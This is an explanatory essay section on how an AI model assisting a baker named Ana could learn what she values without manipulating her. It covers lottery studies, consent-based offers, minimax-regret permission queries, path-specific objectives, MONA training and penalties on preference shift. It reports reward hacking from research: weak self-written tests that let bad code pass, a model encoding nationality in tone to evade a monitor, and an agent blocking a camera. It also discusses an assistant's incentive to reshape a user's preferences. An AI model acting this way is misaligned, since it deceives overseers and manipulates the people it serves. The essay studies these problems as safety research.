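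Emmons and colleagues proved that free and complete communication can make interference unnecessary. Hypothetical bias is one reason real answers fall short of that ideal. The assistant can get closer by asking about things Ana has already done. For example, she can answer "What did you miss when you were off sick last spring?" without having to predict anything.

### Changes that nobody arranged

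Lotteries come close to the experiment the assistant would like to run, because they give people unearned money at random. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) used the random assignment of prizes among a large sample of Swedish lottery players to estimate how wealth affects work. An early draft, *The Effect of Wealth on Household Labor Supply* (2013), used administrative records for about 2.5 million players.

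Winners' earnings fell modestly but immediately, and they stayed lower. The fall was similar across ages, education levels and sexes. Using a model fitted to the data, Cesarini and colleagues estimate that each extra 100 kronor of unearned income reduces earnings over the rest of a person's life by 17 kronor for a 20-year-old and 4 for a 60-year-old. In the 2015 working paper, the average was 11. Most people apparently keep earning most of what they earned before.

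Lottery winners who keep working still get paid, so their choice doesn't show that most people value their work for itself. If Ana won €100,000, each shift would still bring her €60. She would need the money less, so quitting would suggest that she had been working for the pay. But if she stayed, she might dislike the work and still want the €60. The bakery's switch to fixed salaries would be more informative, because her pay would no longer depend on the shifts she worked.

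An average also can't show what one person would do. Earnings would fall by 10 per cent if everybody worked a tenth less, or if one worker in ten quit and the rest carried on as before. The 2013 draft found that some winners stopped working and others worked less. Since the response was similar across groups, knowing Ana's age, sex and education would hardly help the assistant predict her response. The assistant could use the lottery results to set its starting probability, but would then need evidence about Ana herself.

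Ana's past may already contain evidence of what she values. Suppose the bakery once closed for two weeks to replace an oven and paid everyone in full, and Ana went in anyway to help a colleague test recipes. This is better evidence than the lottery because it concerns her own behaviour when her pay didn't depend on it. But it is only one event, and she may have gone in to please her manager. The assistant should also have her permission to search old messages for events like this, since using information for a new purpose can be an intrusion even when nothing in her life changes.

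The main drawback of relying on events like these is that the right one may not happen in time, or at all. If the bakery closes next month, a switch to fixed salaries the following year will come too late.

### Offers that Ana can refuse

If the assistant needs to see a real choice, it can offer Ana one evening off at full pay. It should tell her it wants to understand what her shifts mean to her, and confirm beforehand that her manager will keep the shift for her. She should be able to refuse without losing any help.

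Someone who loves her work would suffer most from a secret cancellation, but she is also the most likely to turn down an open offer. Her refusal is informative too. Suppose she would refuse with probability 0.7 if she values the work and 0.1 if she doesn't. After a refusal, the probability that she values it is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.7}{0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.1}\approx0.88,$$

and after an acceptance it is 0.25. The assistant has learned a good deal from her refusal without changing anything.

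People may refuse for other reasons. Ana might suspect that the pay won't arrive, or worry that her manager will think less of her. If these concerns raise the chance that she refuses when she doesn't value the work from 0.1 to 0.4, a refusal raises the assistant's probability that she does value it to only 0.64. The assistant can reduce the problem by paying her in advance and asking her why she refused.

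Letting people choose also causes self-selection, meaning that those who accept an offer differ from those who refuse it. Suppose the developer offers paid leave to 1,000 bakers, half of whom value their work, and they respond with the probabilities originally assumed for Ana. About 600 accept, of whom only 150 value their work. If the developer studied only those 600, it would conclude that 25 per cent of bakers value their work, when 50 per cent do. It has to count the refusals as data too. Even then, it would learn little about how those who refused would cope without their work. It should accept that gap, because the only way to fill it is to impose leave on people who don't want it.

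One evening off is weak evidence about a career, since people who love their jobs enjoy an evening off too. If Ana likes it, the assistant could offer her a week, and later a month. Each time, she decides whether to accept, and the assistant confirms that she can have her shifts back. It should pay her no more than her usual wage, so that the money doesn't unduly influence her choice.

Small steps make permanent losses less likely but don't prevent reactivity. The experiments with hidden choices suggest that choosing an evening off may make her like evenings off more. If free evenings are easier for the assistant to provide, it could also time its offers in a way that puts her work at a disadvantage, for example by always choosing nights when her friends are going out.

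### Acting without the answer

The assistant may help Ana more by looking for better jobs than by looking for better evidence of why she works. It wanted to know her reason because it had to choose between recommending a bakery job and a warehouse job, where the right one was worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0. Suppose it finds a third job, in the kitchen of a large hotel, where she would do some baking and earn nearly as much as in the warehouse. If this job is worth 7 to her whatever her reason for working, the probe is worth 8.5 − 7 = 1.5, compared with 3.5 before. If the job is worth 9, the probe is worth nothing, because no response would change the recommendation.

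Minimax regret lets the assistant choose without relying on its probabilities. For each option, the assistant works out the most Ana could lose by taking it instead of the best one, then picks the option with the smallest such loss. She could lose 10 by taking either the bakery or the warehouse job, but only 3 by taking the hotel job, which is worth 7. The method in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) also stops asking questions once this loss is acceptably small, because further answers aren't worth the trouble. In the paper's tests, policies chosen by minimax regret came much closer to the true optimum than policies that maximised the worst-case reward.

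*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies the idea to side effects. Its agent describes the world as a list of features and sorts them into three groups: those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. Until the person gives permission, the agent treats the features it is unsure about as ones it must not change, and it finds the best plan within those limits.

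Asking about every uncertain feature would be tedious, so the agent first works out which ones matter. A feature matters only if the agent would change it under some possible set of permissions. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a carpet it may not be allowed to dirty, and other routes involve opening a door or moving boxes. The robot never asks about a box that none of its best routes would disturb.

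If the agent can ask about only *k* features, it picks the question with the smallest maximum regret:

$$\min_{q}\;\max_{q',\,c}\;\big[u(q',c)-u(q,c)\big].$$

Here *q* and *q′* are sets of *k* features the system could ask about, *c* is the set of features the person would let it change, and *u*(*q*, *c*) is the value of the best plan available after the person answers.

Suppose the assistant is helping Ana train for a better job before the bakery closes, and it may ask for only one permission.

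| Plan | What the assistant would need permission to change | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Free online lessons | Nothing | 2 |
| A placement through her manager | Whether her manager knows she is leaving | 7 |
| A paid weekend course | Her savings | 6 |
| A full evening course | Her savings and her Thursday shift | 10 |

If the AI asks about telling the manager, the worst case is that she says no but would have let it use her savings. She gets 2 instead of 6, a regret of 4. If it asks about the savings or the Thursday shift, the worst case is that she says no but would have let it tell the manager, a regret of 5. So it asks about the manager. The evening course is the best plan, but it needs two permissions, so no single question could make it available.

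Sometimes an agent has no acceptable plan to fall back on. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) have the agent ask one question at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that there is none, in which case it says so and stops. In one of their examples, two plans both need permission for the same change, which the person would allow with probability 0.5. Each plan also needs permission for a change of its own, which the person would allow with probability 0.6. An agent that first asks about a change most likely to be allowed needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking first about the change that both plans need lowers the average to 1.7, because a refusal rules out both plans at once.

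For Ana, this might mean asking first whether she would give up evening work, and then whether she would rather move house or spend her savings. The assistant needs to know only what it may change, which is often easier for her to say than whether she bakes for love or money.

This approach protects only the features on the list. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents that are unaware of their side effects, such as one that dirties a rug while pushing a box across it. An agent can't ask about something missing from its model, so Ana's assistant can't ask about a friendship on the Thursday shift if it sees only a calendar. The first of the two methods by Zhang and colleagues also assumes that one permission is no evidence about another, but Ana's refusal to give up Thursdays might well be evidence about Fridays.

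Caution can be harmful too. If the bakery is closing, Ana can't keep her job there, and an assistant that waited for certainty could leave her unemployed. She may also eventually face a choice with no good compromise, such as whether to spend three years training as a pastry chef. By then it would help to know more about what she wants.

### Ignoring gains that come from changing the person

An assistant that keeps learning while it works may still score higher by changing what Ana wants, however it collects its evidence. One response is to leave any gain from such a change out of its score.

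Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" ones, such as a person's political beliefs. A part is delicate if designers can't easily say what they want it to be and deliberate influence on it could do harm. A path-specific objective counts the effects of an action on reward except those that pass through the delicate parts. To choose an action *a*, the agent maximises

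$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a},$$

which is the total reward it would get from taking *a* and then following policy π if the delicate parts *Z* developed as they would have under a default action *ā*.

In the paper's main example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The designers of the new agent treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the agent's score as though the person stayed where they were. The agent then gains nothing by pushing them, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, the agent takes the short path, because it can still respond to the person's position even though it has no reason to change it.

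In Ana's case, this would stop the assistant from using bonuses to put her off baking. The assistant that took its test result as final expected to score 6.60 with bonuses and 6.25 without them. If its designers calculate the score as though the bonuses left her preferences unchanged, both tests score 6.25. But treating her preferences as delicate isn't enough, because the assistant could still repeat the test until she happened to stop working, which would change its conclusion about her without changing her. The designers would have to protect the conclusion as well. The counterfactual method of Armstrong and colleagues does this, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe it as a special case of their own method.

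A system with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. "Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" also describes a test on a simulated recommender system in which users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate parts are "stable", meaning that they come to little harm when nobody is trying to influence them. The experiments on rewards suggest that Ana's interest in baking may not be stable.

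In practice, designers also need a correct map of what causes what. Even with experiments, they generally need further assumptions to identify path-specific effects that span more than one step. They must observe something about people's beliefs or preferences, and someone has to make the moral decision about which parts of a person's life are delicate.

### Rewarding plans that seem good in advance

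The assistant needs more than one step to put Ana off baking with bonuses, and it gains nothing until it can score well by freeing her evenings. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that stops a later reward from encouraging an earlier step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits it only with

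$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. The overseer's approval is what separates this method from the purely short-sighted ones that favour clickbait.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It got a reward for correct tests, then another for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on high-quality tests not used in training.

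Another experiment is closer to covert influence. A language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made each loan decision using only the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances less favourably for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality in its decisions. In the third setting, a simple grid world, an agent with ordinary training learned to block a camera so that it could collect a reward twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

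These results are encouraging because the overseer didn't have to detect the trick. But the tasks were artificial, and the two with language models had only two steps each. The method also has four known weaknesses:

- It doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as flattering someone.
- The agent still gains by persuading the overseer that a bad action is a good one.
- It may miss excellent plans whose merits the overseer can't see beforehand.
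- The problem returns if approval depends on results. When a frozen copy of a model completed the loan task and its success determined the approval, the hidden signals came back.

The last weakness matters a great deal for Ana, because if she rates the month of bonuses after it has put her off baking, her rating may reward the assistant for changing her. The assistant gains nothing from the change if she instead judges the plan beforehand, knowing that it could put her off her work. MONA therefore adds a technical reason to the moral one for asking Ana about a probe before it begins. However, she can approve a plan wisely only if the assistant describes it honestly, and under this method the assistant can still gain by making the plan sound better than it is.

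### Charging the learner for changes in preference

A path-specific objective makes the assistant indifferent to changing Ana, while a penalty gives it an incentive to avoid changing her. For example, Carroll and colleagues gave their simulated recommender extra reward for suiting tastes it hadn't shaped.

Real designers would have to estimate how users' tastes change, so the researchers also trained the system with an estimated model of users. They scored it by adding its engagement to its value under each of two sets of tastes it hadn't shaped. The penalised system scored 15.52, nearly as much as the 16.05 it reached with perfect knowledge, while the unpenalised one scored only 3.36. When the researchers also estimated the tastes used for scoring, the penalised system still scored higher, but the unpenalised one appeared to score 7.17, more than twice its true score, so much of the harm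 didn't show.

The size of the penalty is also difficult to set. With Ana, the bonuses raise the assistant's expected score by 0.35 and have a 10 per cent chance of removing a real interest. A penalty of more than 0.35 / 0.10 = 3.5 for each interest lost would make the bonuses lower its expected score overall. The assistant's gain depends on how much easier it is to provide free evenings than good work, so a larger difference would require a larger penalty.

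A penalty can also discourage help. If the assistant finds Ana a pottery class and she comes to love pottery more than baking, a rule that penalizes every change it causes in her preferences would penalize it for finding the class. Designers could exempt changes that she agrees to beforehand, but the assistant would again have to ask her.

The table shows how far each method deals with the five risks. The last three rows list ways of training a learner, which designers can combine with any of the other methods.

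| Method | No consent | Deception | Permanent harm | Reactivity | Rigging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical questions | Low, if she can decline to answer | Low, if the questions are honest | Very low | Low, though a question can strengthen an inclination | Remains, through wording and timing |
| Changes that nobody arranged | Low, if she lets the assistant use her records | None needed | None added | None added | Low, but the assistant can pick which evidence to count |
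| Open offers in small steps | Low, if she can freely refuse | Low | Lower, but grows with each step | Remains | Remains, through the choice of offers |
| Acting without the answer and asking permission | Low for listed features | Low | Low for listed features | Low | Lower, but the assistant gains from a "yes" |
| Path-specific objectives | Remains | Remains | Remains for accidental harm | Remains for accidental changes | Low, if designers protect both her preferences and the conclusion |
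| MONA | Remains, unless she is the overseer | Lower for tricks that take several steps | Lower, if the overseer foresees the harm | Lower, if the overseer foresees the change | Lower over several steps, remains within one |
| Penalties on preference shift | Remains | Remains | Lower for lasting changes in preference only | Lower | Lower, if the penalty is large enough |
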